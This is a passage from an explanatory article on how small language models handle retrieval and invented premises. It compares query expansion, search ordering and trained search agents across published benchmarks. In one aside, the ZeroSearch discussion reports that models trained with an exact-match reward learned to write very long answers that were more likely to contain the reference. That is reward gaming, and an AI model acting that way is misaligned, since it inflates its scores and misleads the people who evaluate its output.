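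Sengupta and Wang tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions from each of the 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue datasets. Each question requires facts from more than one passage. Plain RAG searches once, using the question itself. Search-o1 lets the model search repeatedly as it reasons, and GraphAnchor builds a graph of people, things and their relationships as it searches. The table shows exact-match scores in per cent.

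| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then search | 29.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| GraphAnchor | 22.4 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 17.9 |
| Plain RAG | 26.8 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 17.3 |
| Search-o1 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 12.3 |

GraphAnchor did better on HotpotQA, but it failed to complete about 43% of the questions across the three datasets, so its scores are hard to compare with the others. The lead over plain RAG is modest, at about 44 of the 1,500 questions. A developer may learn more from Search-o1's poor score. With this small model, reasoning and searching repeatedly did worse than a single search on the user's own words.

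In the published counts, the model's first guess was wrong on 1,289 questions, and the full method corrected 163 of them, or about one in eight. The first guess was right on 211 questions, but the method got 71 of those wrong, or about a third. Searching therefore produced a net gain of 92 correct answers.

It is less clear that the guesses improved the search. In one test, the researchers kept the passages found with the guess but hid the guess and its explanation from the model when it wrote the final answer. Average exact match fell to 14.4%, below plain RAG's 17.3%, and plain RAG scored higher on each of the three datasets. If the guess had led to better passages, the model should probably have scored higher than plain RAG. The guess may have helped mainly by giving the model something to fall back on when the passages were inconclusive. The prompts may have differed in other ways, so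 the comparison isn't decisive. A better test would give the model its guess and passages found using the question alone.

Two examples from HotpotQA show when the method works. In the first, the question was which conference Justin Bannan's college football team belongs to. The model's guess was the Big Ten, based on the false premise that Bannan had played for Penn State. A search for "Bannan, played college football for, Penn State" retrieved a passage showing that he had played for Colorado. Another passage showed that Colorado had moved to the Pac-12, the reference answer. (Colorado has since returned to the Big 12.) The name "Bannan" came from the question, and plain RAG retrieved the same passage about him.

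The other question depended on a 1940 film that the model could not recall. The model filled its statements with placeholders, the search returned material about the wrong film, and the final answer was wrong. Sengupta and Wang conclude that the method works when the model has a reasonable guess and can do harm when it has none. They tested only short factual questions on general subjects, not questions about rules.

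### Adding invented text to a query

Search researchers have studied a similar idea called query expansion, which means adding related text to a query before searching. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called HyDE, in which a language model writes a hypothetical document that answers the question, and the system searches for real documents with similar embeddings. The hypothetical document may contain false details, but the researchers argued that compressing it into an embedding filters them out.

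A common version averages the embedding of the question with that of the invented document:

v = (g(q) + g(d)) / 2

Here g is the network that produces the embeddings, q is the question and d is the invented document. Query2doc, a related method for keyword search, repeats the question several times and adds the invented text once. Both methods keep the user's words in the search, unlike a plan that consists only of sub-questions about an invented rule.

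These methods can work well with small models. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three fact-checking datasets. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, HyDE with Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of relevant evidence in the top five results from 26.8% to 36.7%.

The researchers then checked whether the real evidence supported anything in the "hypothetical" documents. In 73% of these cases, it supported at least one sentence of the text from Llama 3.1 8B, so the model was repeating something relevant it had already learned. They then split the search results for all seven models they tested by whether the text contained such a sentence. With GPT-4o-mini, HyDE found 40.0% of the evidence when it did and 23.4% when it did not, compared with 26.8% for all claims without HyDE. The pattern was similar for the other models. But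 claims that a model has learned nothing about may also be harder to search for, and the 26.8% baseline includes both easy and hard claims.

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They asked Llama 3 8B each question to see whether it knew the answer, then compared searches with and without expansion separately for known and unknown questions. They used NDCG@10, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, adding an invented answer to a keyword search raised the score by 4.0 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 1.1 points when it did not.

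Rewriting the question without trying to answer it was safer. With keyword search, this raised the score by 1.8 points when the model knew the answer and left it unchanged when it did not. With an embedding retriever, both methods lowered the score, more so when the model did not know the answer. There were exceptions, including keyword search on biomedical questions, where the model's knowledge made little difference.

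Whether expansion helps also depends on the quality of the retriever. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari, 2026) tested expansion with Gemma 2 9B. On one set of web searches, Query2doc raised the score of ordinary keyword search from 50.6 to 63.2, but lowered the score of SPLADE, a stronger retriever that has learned which words matter, from 73.1 to 58.5. Expansion may therefore start to harm results after a developer upgrades the retriever.

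Jaiswal and colleagues also counted the added terms that no relevant document supported. HyDE added about 57 per query and Query2doc about 28. Filtering out most of them left the ranking of the results about as good as before. Many unsupported terms are apparently harmless, so their number is a poor measure of damage. The share of HyDE's terms that were unsupported varied little with model size, from 64% with a generator of 0.5 billion parameters to 57% with one of 9 billion.

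A plausible wrong answer may be more harmful than clutter. In *Ruling Out to Rule In*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter model write hypotheses for medical questions, and Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions from the retrieved passages. HyDE raised accuracy from 39.7% to 46.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but lowered it from 60.5% to 42.2% on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical set. The researchers attribute such losses to hypotheses that pull the search towards similar but incorrect conditions. That may be only part of the explanation, since 42.2% is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

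Their remedy is to write two hypotheses, one for the likely answer (H⁺) and one for the most tempting mistake (H⁻), and to score each document d by

S(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ × sim(d, H⁻)

where sim is the similarity of the embeddings and λ sets the size of the penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B answering, accuracy rose to 49.2% on MedQA and 75.6% on BioASQ. The method depends on a model that can tell the likely answer from the tempting mistake. A small model that believes in its offside rule would put the rule in H⁺, and the formula would then push the search away from the truth.

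### When a wrong guess lands near the answer

These results suggest that a wrong guess is most useful when it is the same kind of thing as the answer and the search keeps the names in the question. Penn State and Colorado are both college teams, and *Unity* and *Syndicate* belong to the same series, so a passage about the right one can lead the model to replace the wrong one. The final prompt in Sengupta and Wang's method also labels the guess as a guess, which leaves the model free to reject it.

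An invented rule usually lacks these advantages. It often has no true counterpart for the search to find. The model states it as a fact, and the sub-questions built on it drift away from what the user asked. For example, a query about the penalty for consecutive throw-ins no longer mentions the goal or the striker. The invented offside rule does have a true counterpart, because a real clause covers offside and throw-ins together. None of the experiments compared guessed names with invented rules, so I infer this distinction from how the searches work.

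The simplest precaution is to search with the user's original question as well as the model's own queries, and to reserve some space in the prompt for those results. This takes one extra search, and a passage such as the Law 11 exemption may then still appear even when the plan is wrong. It does not help if the Laws don't cover the question.

Developers can also reword the prompt. *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model not to "invent narrow facts not implied by the query". This may discourage embellishment, but a model that treats an invented rule as real is unlikely to apply the instruction to that rule.

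### Writing down the rules before planning

Another approach is to make the model state its assumptions before it plans. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, propose a two-stage method. The language model first describes the problem by listing the things involved, the properties that can change, the possible actions and the constraints, without proposing a solution. It then writes a plan using only that description.

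The researchers compared their method with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on tasks such as scheduling medication and planning routes. They rated constraint violations as "low" and unstated assumptions as "rare" with their method, compared with "medium" and "frequent" for chain of thought. This evidence is weak because they rated selected examples themselves, reported no error rates, and used large models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tasks also stated many of the rules, whereas a model answering a question about a throw-in has to supply them itself.

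For the throw-in question, the list might include "Constraint: offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half." The false rule is now on its own line, where a person or a program can find it before it affects any queries. Kumar and Rana acknowledge that errors in the description carry over into the plan. Their instruction to use only the description could make matters worse, because it tells the model to treat the invented rule as binding.

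A retrieval system could instead turn each constraint on the list into an open question before planning, such as "Does offside apply when a player receives the ball directly from a throw-in?", and search for the answer. It would then plan only with the constraints that the passages support and mark the others as unknown. A heading that says "Constraints" in the first prompt may encourage a model to invent one, much as the menu in *Phantom Guardrails* offered a place for a "special-rule violation". A more neutral wording is "List any rules you are relying on, and write 'none' if there are none". Kumar and Rana did not test this version, and it will miss any rule that the model relies on without writing it down.

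## Retrieving before, during or after the reasoning

In the football examples, the model planned every search before it read any passages. A developer can instead have the system search on the user's question before the model starts to reason, search between reasoning steps, or search for passages to correct a full draft. The order determines what the model has read when it states a premise, and whether that premise ends up in a query.

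*Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026), a review of work released up to May 2026, distinguishes scheduled retrieval from adaptive retrieval. In scheduled retrieval, the developer fixes the search points in advance. In adaptive retrieval, the reasoning so far and the passages already found affect when to search, what to search for or when to stop. An invented rule in the reasoning can influence all three decisions.

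### One search on the user's question

The simplest order is to search once with the user's exact words and put the results in the prompt before the model reasons. An invented premise cannot distort this search, and the Law 11 exemption would probably be in the prompt before the model could invent its offside rule. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system for small models that retrieves everything up front, then has the local model write its answer in one pass.

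The drawback of retrieving only before the reasoning is that a question doesn't always mention what the model needs to look up. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia article that matches the question doesn't name the country. A reader first has to learn that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then look up the company. A model that gets only one search has to supply the country from memory, and may invent it.

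A single search can make a small model less accurate than no search. Ji, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of three datasets, and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. On HotpotQA, the model scored 33.0% when it reasoned step by step without retrieval and 37.2% when it was given ten passages from one search. With the same passages-from-one-search setup, its score fell from 28.0% to 22.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 9.0% to 6.8% on MuSiQue. Passages that cover only the first half of a question may distract the model from the second half. The two prompts may also have encouraged different amounts of reasoning.

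### A search after every sentence

Khot and colleagues proposed IRCoT, short for interleaved retrieval guided by chain of thought, to find facts that the question doesn't mention. It works as follows:

1. Search with the user's question and keep the top paragraphs.
2. Have the model write the next sentence of its reasoning, based on the question, the paragraphs and its earlier sentences. If it writes more than one sentence, discard the rest.
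3. Stop if the sentence contains "answer is:" or if it is the eighth.
4. Otherwise, search with that sentence, add the new paragraphs to the collection (up to 15 in total) and return to step 2.

The model then answers the question from scratch, using the collected paragraphs but not the sentences it wrote during the search. Khot and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the answer from the first chain. Answering afresh also limits the harm from an invented sentence, which can affect the final prompt only through the paragraphs it was used to retrieve.

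One MuSiQue question asks about the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. Without retrieval, GPT-3 attributed the album to the band The The, gave the band's birthplace as London and answered "Tower of London". With IRCoT, it identified the performer as Jane Siberry, who was born in Toronto, and correctly answered "Casa Loma".

The researchers read GPT-3's reasoning on 40 questions from each of four datasets to see whether such corrections were common. They counted a chain as faulty if at least one of its facts was untrue. IRCoT produced 50% fewer faulty chains on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultiHopQA than a single search on the question did. Chains written without retrieval had the most errors.

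This count used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and prompts with worked examples, so it is only indirect evidence about a small model that reasons without examples. The samples were also small. If one search had left ten faulty chains out of 40, a 50% reduction would mean five fewer faulty chains. The researchers counted errors only in the final chains, which GPT-3 wrote after the search was over, so the count leaves out any false sentences used as queries during the search.

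The researchers also tested smaller models from Google's instruction-tuned Flan-T5 family, again with worked examples. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, IRCoT found more of the necessary paragraphs than one search did at every model size. The answers also improved at every size except the smallest, 0.2 billion parameters. With IRCoT, the 3-billion-parameter model gave better answers on all three datasets than GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, did with one search. These results show that small models can benefit from searching between steps, but not that they invented fewer facts, because the Flan-T5 models gave their final answers without any reasoning to check.

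IRCoT is vulnerable to false premises because it uses only the latest sentence as its query. If the model writes the false sentence "Offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half, with some exceptions," the system searches for exactly that. The results take up some of the 15 places, and the model's next sentence will probably build on the error. The paragraphs retrieved with the user's question offer some protection, since they are in the prompt before the model writes its first sentence.

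Keeping earlier passages may matter a great deal. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used text-davinci-003 to build their own version of a system that searches with the previous sentence. It scored 39.0% exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA, no better than the 39.4% for one search on the question. This may be because their version, unlike IRCoT, discarded earlier passages after each new search. The researchers suggest that the previous sentence often concerns different people or things from the next one, and both explanations may be right.

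### Letting the model decide when to search

IRCoT searches after nearly every sentence, whether or not the model needs one. Other methods search only when the model requests it or when a measure of its confidence is low. This can reduce the number of searches, but an invented rule may go unchecked because nothing triggers a search.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a model alternates among thoughts, actions and observations. The model can search for a Wikipedia page and receive its first five sentences, look up the next sentence that contains a given phrase, or finish with an answer. It learns this routine from worked examples in the prompt. For factual questions, the examples follow every thought with an action, so the model searches often. But it chooses what to search for, and nothing requires it to look up the claim it has just made.

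Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts from ReAct, and the same number from ordinary chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. ReAct's failures came mostly from faulty reasoning (47%), including getting stuck in a loop, and from searches that returned nothing useful (23%). Among the correct attempts, 6% of those from ReAct and 14% of those from chain of thought contained invented facts or reasoning.

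The figure of zero is probably too low, because each failure seems to have received only one label, and an invention that followed a useless search may have counted as a search failure. Despite its fewer inventions, ReAct scored lower than chain of thought on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%). With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods tested. It became the best after the researchers trained these models on 3,000 ReAct attempts that ended in correct answers.

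FLARE, the method that Jiang and colleagues proposed, uses the model's confidence in each word. The model first drafts its next sentence without any passages. The system then applies a threshold θ, between 0 and 1:

- If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stays.
- If any token falls below θ, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence with the results.

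The system never searches when θ = 0 and searches for every sentence when θ = 1. Jiang and colleagues recognised that a false draft makes a poor query. In their example, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability words from the query or replaces the draft with a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

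With text-davinci-003, FLARE scored 51.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 39.4% for a single search. But searching more often can also hurt, since unneeded passages can disrupt reasoning that was going well. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once the system searched for more than half of the sentences.

But a false statement passes FLARE's test if the model generates it with high confidence. "Offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half" consists of ordinary words in a likely order. A token's probability reflects how predictable the wording is, and false statements can have very predictable wording. FLARE relies on the observation that large models tend to be well calibrated, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. That may not hold for a small model. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, reinforcement learning also raised the probability that models assigned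 to their own falsehoods, which could lift some of those falsehoods above FLARE's threshold.

Checking for agreement between several attempts has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues had PaLM write 21 chains of thought for each question and switched to ReAct only if fewer than half agreed on an answer. This raised the HotpotQA score to 34.2%. But if a model invents the same offside rule in 15 of the 21 chains, their answers will probably agree and the model won't search.

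*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets a reasoning model decide when to retrieve. The model is instructed to write a query between special markers whenever it lacks knowledge. The system then pauses the reasoning, runs the search and has the same model condense the documents in a separate pass. It inserts the condensed version into the chain, and the model continues reasoning.

The researchers developed this method after noticing how often reasoning models express doubt. On a set of hard science questions, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average. A model gives no such cue when it states a rule flatly, and the small models in *Refusing the Impossible* rarely expressed doubt when they accepted an impossible request.

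The condensing step creates another risk, because the model relies partly on its earlier reasoning to decide what is relevant in the documents. If that reasoning contains the invented offside rule, the model may keep the passage on free kicks and drop the clause that exempts throw-ins.

### Revising a finished draft

The third option is to correct the reasoning after the model has finished it. *RAT*, short for retrieval-augmented thoughts (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), starts with a complete zero-shot chain of thought. The system searches with the task and the first step, and the model uses the results to revise that step. The system then adds the second step to the search and the model revises again, and so on through the last step.

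RAT searches at every step, regardless of the model's confidence. Each round also rewrites all the steps so far, so a passage found at the fourth step can still correct the first. This takes a lot of computation. If a draft has six steps of 50 tokens each and every step stays the same length when revised, the model writes 300 tokens for the draft and another 1,050 for the revisions.

However, the model drafts all its steps before it receives any passages. If the first step states the invented offside rule, later steps may already cover its exceptions and the resulting free kick. Correcting the first step leaves those later steps in the draft, and they enter the retrieval queries as the model reaches them. The model then has to abandon a line of reasoning, which is harder than changing a detail.

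Wang and colleagues argue that invented details usually don't prevent a useful search. One draft dated the start of the American Civil War to 12 April 1860, and a search still found the correct year, 1861. The argument is convincing for dates, but less so for an invented rule with no true counterpart.

CodeLlama-7B was the only small model tested, and only on programming. The table shows the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four sets.

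| Method | CodeLlama-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.3% | 59.5% |
| Chain of thought | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| One search, five examples retrieved | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| RAT | 39.0% | 67.6% |

For the small model, RAT beat a single search by only about one percentage point. On MBPP+, one of the four sets, the model scored 39.1% with RAT and 41.2% when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that smaller models are less able to learn from text in their prompts, and they doubt that RAT would help far weaker models such as GPT-2.

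Ji and colleagues argue that a single invented claim, if uncorrected, can ruin a small model's reasoning. Their method, DEC, has the model split the question into sub-questions without answering any of them. It then retrieves passages for each sub-question in turn, adding names from earlier answers to it where needed. They compared DEC on factual questions with SearChain and GenGround, which draft answers and then correct them. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.2% with DEC, 40.2% with SearChain and 36.2% with GenGround.

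Part of DEC's advantage comes from a separate model that picks out keywords for the search. Without it, DEC still scored 46.0% on HotpotQA, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it fell to 42.6%, below SearChain's 48.6%, so the results don't show whether planning with questions is better than correcting a draft. A sub-question can presuppose an invented rule, so Ji and colleagues go too far in describing DEC's list of sub-questions as "hallucination-free".

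### Prompted and trained search on small models

More recent experiments compare several orders of retrieval and reasoning on the same small models. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used seven question sets and five Google results per search. The table shows the average exact match, in per cent, for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
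|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 14.7 | 18.1 | 17.4 |
| One search on the question | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Search-o1 (prompted) | 17.2 | 22.3 | 22.1 |
| Search-R1 (trained) | 28.1 | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| ZeroSearch (trained) | 31.7 | 31.0 | 39.1 |

Overall, all three models did worse when prompted to search as they reasoned (Search-o1) than with one search on the question. Sengupta and Wang found the same order. On the three question sets that mostly need a single fact, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.5% with one search and 23.8% with Search-o1, but Search-o1 was slightly ahead on the four sets that need several facts, at 20.8% against 18.8%. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern, while Qwen2.5-3B did worse with Search-o1 on both types.

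Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FutureMind*, found a much larger benefit from Search-o1. They tested only questions that need several facts, retrieved ten results per search and accepted any answer that covered the reference answer. Average accuracy rose from 18.2% with one search to 24.4% with Search-o1 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 25.4% to 36.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.9% to 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

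The two studies' results differ even for the same model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-o1 beat one search by 4 points in Sun and colleagues' test and by 28 points in Yang and colleagues'. Prompts, scoring and the number of results may therefore matter as much as the order. A developer can't rely on a published table to choose the better order and would have to try both.

Yang and colleagues also tested written search plans. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 30.7% without a plan, 22.2% with plans written by a 3-billion-parameter model, and 31.9% with plans from a 72-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 36.7% to 39.0% with plans written by a model of its own size. The smallest models may do better if they start searching without a plan.

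Training has a larger effect than any of these prompts. *Search-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write queries as it reasons, and reports average relative gains of 41% and 20% over RAG methods for two models. *ReSearch* (2025) trains a model from scratch to combine reasoning with search, using rewards based on the final outcome and no examples of good reasoning steps.

ZeroSearch avoids the cost of running a real search engine during training by having a second language model write five short documents for each query. This second model's prompt includes the correct answer. Some of the documents are deliberately unhelpful, and their share rises as training goes on. The training updates exclude the words of these documents, so the model being trained practises reading invented text without learning to write it. In the tests, the trained model used Google for its searches.

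For all the trained methods in their comparison, Sun and colleagues based the reward only on the answer:

reward = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Casa Loma" and the model answers "the Casa Loma castle", the reward is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. The researchers had first tried exact match, but the models learned to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one.

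Some of the gain from training did not come from searching. Training Qwen2.5-7B in the same way but without a search engine raised its score to 25.7%, about the same as a single search without training. Training it to search with Search-R1 raised the score to 38.2%. Search-R1 also did better on question sets outside the training data, such as PopQA, where it scored 51.6%, compared with 17.8% for a single search.

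Trained agents may be less likely to rely on a premise they invented with high confidence, because training rewards searches that lead to right answers whether or not the model was uncertain. In one run with Llama 3.2 3B, the number of searches fell at first, as the model stopped making redundant ones, and then rose sharply along with the reward. But the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so it can reinforce invented premises, as it did in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments. According to Poudel and colleagues, a later method, StepSearch, also rewards individual searches for bringing in new information. This could still reward a search for an invented rule, since that search can also bring in new information.

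### Choosing an order

Whichever order a developer chooses, the search on the user's question should come first, and its results should stay in the prompt. Further searches are most useful when the question depends on facts the user doesn't mention.

The second and third columns of the table are mostly inferences from how the methods work. Among these experiments, only the hand counts with GPT-3 and PaLM measure invented facts directly, and neither used a small model.

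| Order | Premises it can catch | Premises it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search on the question | Those that passages matching the question contradict | Those about facts the question doesn't mention | One search and one answer |
| Search after each sentence (IRCoT) | Also those contradicted by results for the latest sentence | Those that steer the next search towards similar but genuine rules | Up to eight model calls, a search after most of them, and a final answer |
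| Search at low confidence (FLARE) | Those with at least one improbable word | Those the model states confidently | A draft of every sentence, with a search and a rewrite for some |
| Search when the model chooses (ReAct, Search-o1) | Those the model decides to look up | Those it takes for granted | Varies by question; Search-o1 adds a pass to condense the results |
| Trained search agent (Search-R1, ZeroSearch) | Possibly more, if the model has learned to search more often | Those that still lead to right answers in training | Reinforcement learning, then several searches per question |
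| Draft, then revise (RAT) | Those that results for any step contradict | Those that shaped the whole draft or have no true counterpart | A full draft, then a search and a longer rewrite for each step |

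## Whether a small model uses the passage that contradicts it

Any of these orders can put the right passage in the prompt, but the model still has to use it. Suppose the prompt contains the Law 11 exemption for throw-ins, but the model writes that offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half. The answer will be wrong even though the retriever found the right passage.

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well small models use the text they are given. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers put in the prompt.

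### Passages that contain the answer

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. Four of them first answered 1,000 short factual questions without passages. A question counted as known to a model if the model's answer was an exact match, and as unknown otherwise. The models then answered again with passages from an embedding search, and again with an oracle passage. All the passages came from a collection of 500,000, about 2% of English Wikipedia.

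The table shows exact match, in per cent, on the 756 questions for which the collection contained an oracle passage. Without passages, all scores would be 0 in the "unknown" rows and 100 in the "known" rows, because that is how Pandey sorted the questions.

| Questions and passages | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, embedding search | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown, oracle passage | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
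| Known, embedding search | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known, oracle passage | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Even with an oracle passage, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer alone. It also missed 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. The 360-million-parameter model answered no questions correctly with passages, but it had answered only 11 correctly without them.

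Whether retrieval is worthwhile overall depends on how many questions the model already knows. The 7B model knew 18.5%. With embedding search it gained 8.0% of the unknown questions and lost 51.2% of the known ones, so its accuracy changed by

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 percentage points

With oracle passages the same sum gives a gain of 4.2 points.

The result depends on the share of questions the model can already answer correctly without retrieval. If the gains and losses stayed the same, embedding search would break even when that share was 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2), or about 13.5%. At a share of 5%, it would gain about 5 points. The share is probably low for questions about obscure rules, so retrieval could help there even though it hurt in this test, but the gains and losses might well be different on such questions.

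The loss of half the known answers also overstates the harm done by the passages. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly once, possibly by luck, and almost any change to the prompt would lose some of those answers. The same effect inflates the gains on unknown questions. It does not affect the overall change of −3 points, which compares accuracy with and without passages.

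Pandey also told the 3B model to use the context only if it helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. On 200 questions, the model scored 12.5% with this instruction, 12.0% with the usual one and 19.5% without passages, so the new instruction evidently did not help it ignore the passages.

### What counted as an oracle passage

Pandey concludes that small models are limited more by how they use passages than by which passages they get. But for passages that actually settle the question, 14.6% is probably an underestimate.

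An oracle passage only had to contain the words of the answer, so for the question "Who wrote the music for Phantom of the Opera?", a passage about Andrew Lloyd Webber's childhood would have qualified. Qwen2.5-3B replied to this question that it could not tell from the context, and the test counted the reply as a failure. If the passage did not mention the show, the reply was right. Replies that the model could not tell from the context made up 24% of the 7B model's failures with oracle passages.

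Accidental matches were probably common. It would be surprising if 2% of Wikipedia really answered 75.6% of the questions. The top 20 results of the embedding search included a passage with the answer for only 38.2% of the questions from one dataset and 30.6% from the other. So for more than half of the questions with an oracle passage, that passage was not among the 20 most similar to the question. Pandey acknowledges that some matches were accidental, and found that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most one point. But if closer to half of the oracle passages were accidental matches, removing 15% would leave many of them in place.

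Exact-match grading further lowered the scores. A model that wrote that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" got no credit because the reference answer was just "1889". Counting wordy and partial answers as correct would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

Pandey also compressed the weights of the four main models to 4 bits, which can reduce accuracy. Compression is unlikely to explain the losses from retrieval, because Llama 3.1 8B ran at 16 bits and still fell from 24.0% to 17.5% when it received passages from an embedding search. Pandey did not run the oracle test on that model.

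The most common failure was an answer with no meaningful overlap with the passage. Such answers made up 61% of the 7B model's errors. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model wrote that the peninsula is "a large body of water", apparently ignoring its passage and inventing a fact. The study covered only short answers, not chains of thought, so it can't show what happens to a false premise that a model has already written down.

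In Sun and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single Google search helped Qwen2.5-7B. A web search will find a useful passage far more often than a search of 2% of Wikipedia.

### When the passages don't settle the question

Researchers call a context insufficient when it does not contain enough information to answer the question, even if every passage is on the right topic. In Pandey's test of prompts, for example, the retrieved passages lacked the answer to about 130 of the 200 questions. On those, the 3B model scored 10.0% without passages and 3.8% with them, a fall from 13 correct answers to 5. On the other 70 or so, where the passages contained the answer, its score also fell, from 37.1% to 27.1%.

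The model therefore loses more than half of its correct answers when the passages are insufficient. Some of that loss may be harmless, because exact match scores "the passages do not say" as a wrong answer, and someone who asks about a rule would much rather read that than an answer that is actually wrong.

When the corpus contains nothing that confirms or contradicts a premise, as with the invented rule against consecutive throw-ins, the retrieved context is always insufficient to check it. A good model would answer that the passages don't settle the matter. Exact match on ordinary questions gives no credit for that answer, so a developer who relies on that score could choose the wrong model.

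### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reached a much more favourable result by scoring the reasoning. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B generated 10,734 chains of thought on questions from GSM8K, HotpotQA and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Larger language models then scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A chain's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average over its steps, and a chain counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8.

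By this measure, 50% to 69% of each model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning. In Advani's illustration, a model calculating 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The answer is right, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

Averaging the scores of individual steps is a poor way to detect a false premise. With one wrong step, a chain of four scores 0.75 and is classed as flawed, but a chain of five scores 0.8 and passes. If the judges marked each step on its own, a model could state its invented offside rule once, draw four valid conclusions from it and be counted as reasoning well.

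Advani compared conditions with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Supplying context raised the reasoning score by 0.51 to 0.93 standard deviations on HotpotQA and by 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K. The paper's headline range of 0.23 to 0.93 leaves out ARC, where context made almost no difference.

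Asking the models to criticise their own work usually made it worse. Self-critique lowered the reasoning score by 0.14 on average, and an instruction to verify each step lowered it by 0.15. One or the other did harm in 78% of the combinations tested. Advani suggests that small models can produce text that looks like a review but can't actually review their work.

Another, simpler explanation is that a review from memory adds no new information. A model that treats its offside rule as true when it answers will still treat it as true when it rereads the answer. According to the paper's supplement, the self-critique prompt only added "After solving, review your reasoning for any flaws." The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a separate model would check each premise against a source.

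### What the context was

For HotpotQA, the supplied context consisted of the sentences that support the answer. An ideal retriever would return these sentences, so the HotpotQA result matters most for a retrieval pipeline.

According to the supplement, the context for GSM8K and ARC came from a "ground-truth decomposition", apparently a breakdown of the correct solution. The gain on GSM8K therefore shows that small models reason better when they are given the solution, but the experiment did not test retrieval.

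The scoring may also have favoured the models that received context. Under the prompt in the supplement, the judge assesses whether the context "fully and correctly" supports each step. A model that has read the context can score well by restating it, while a model without it may lose marks for a true statement that the context omits. This would exaggerate both the benefit of supplying context and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. The main text and the supplement also list different judges and temperature settings, so it is hard to tell which procedure produced the published figures.

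### Why a larger share can mean fewer hallucinations

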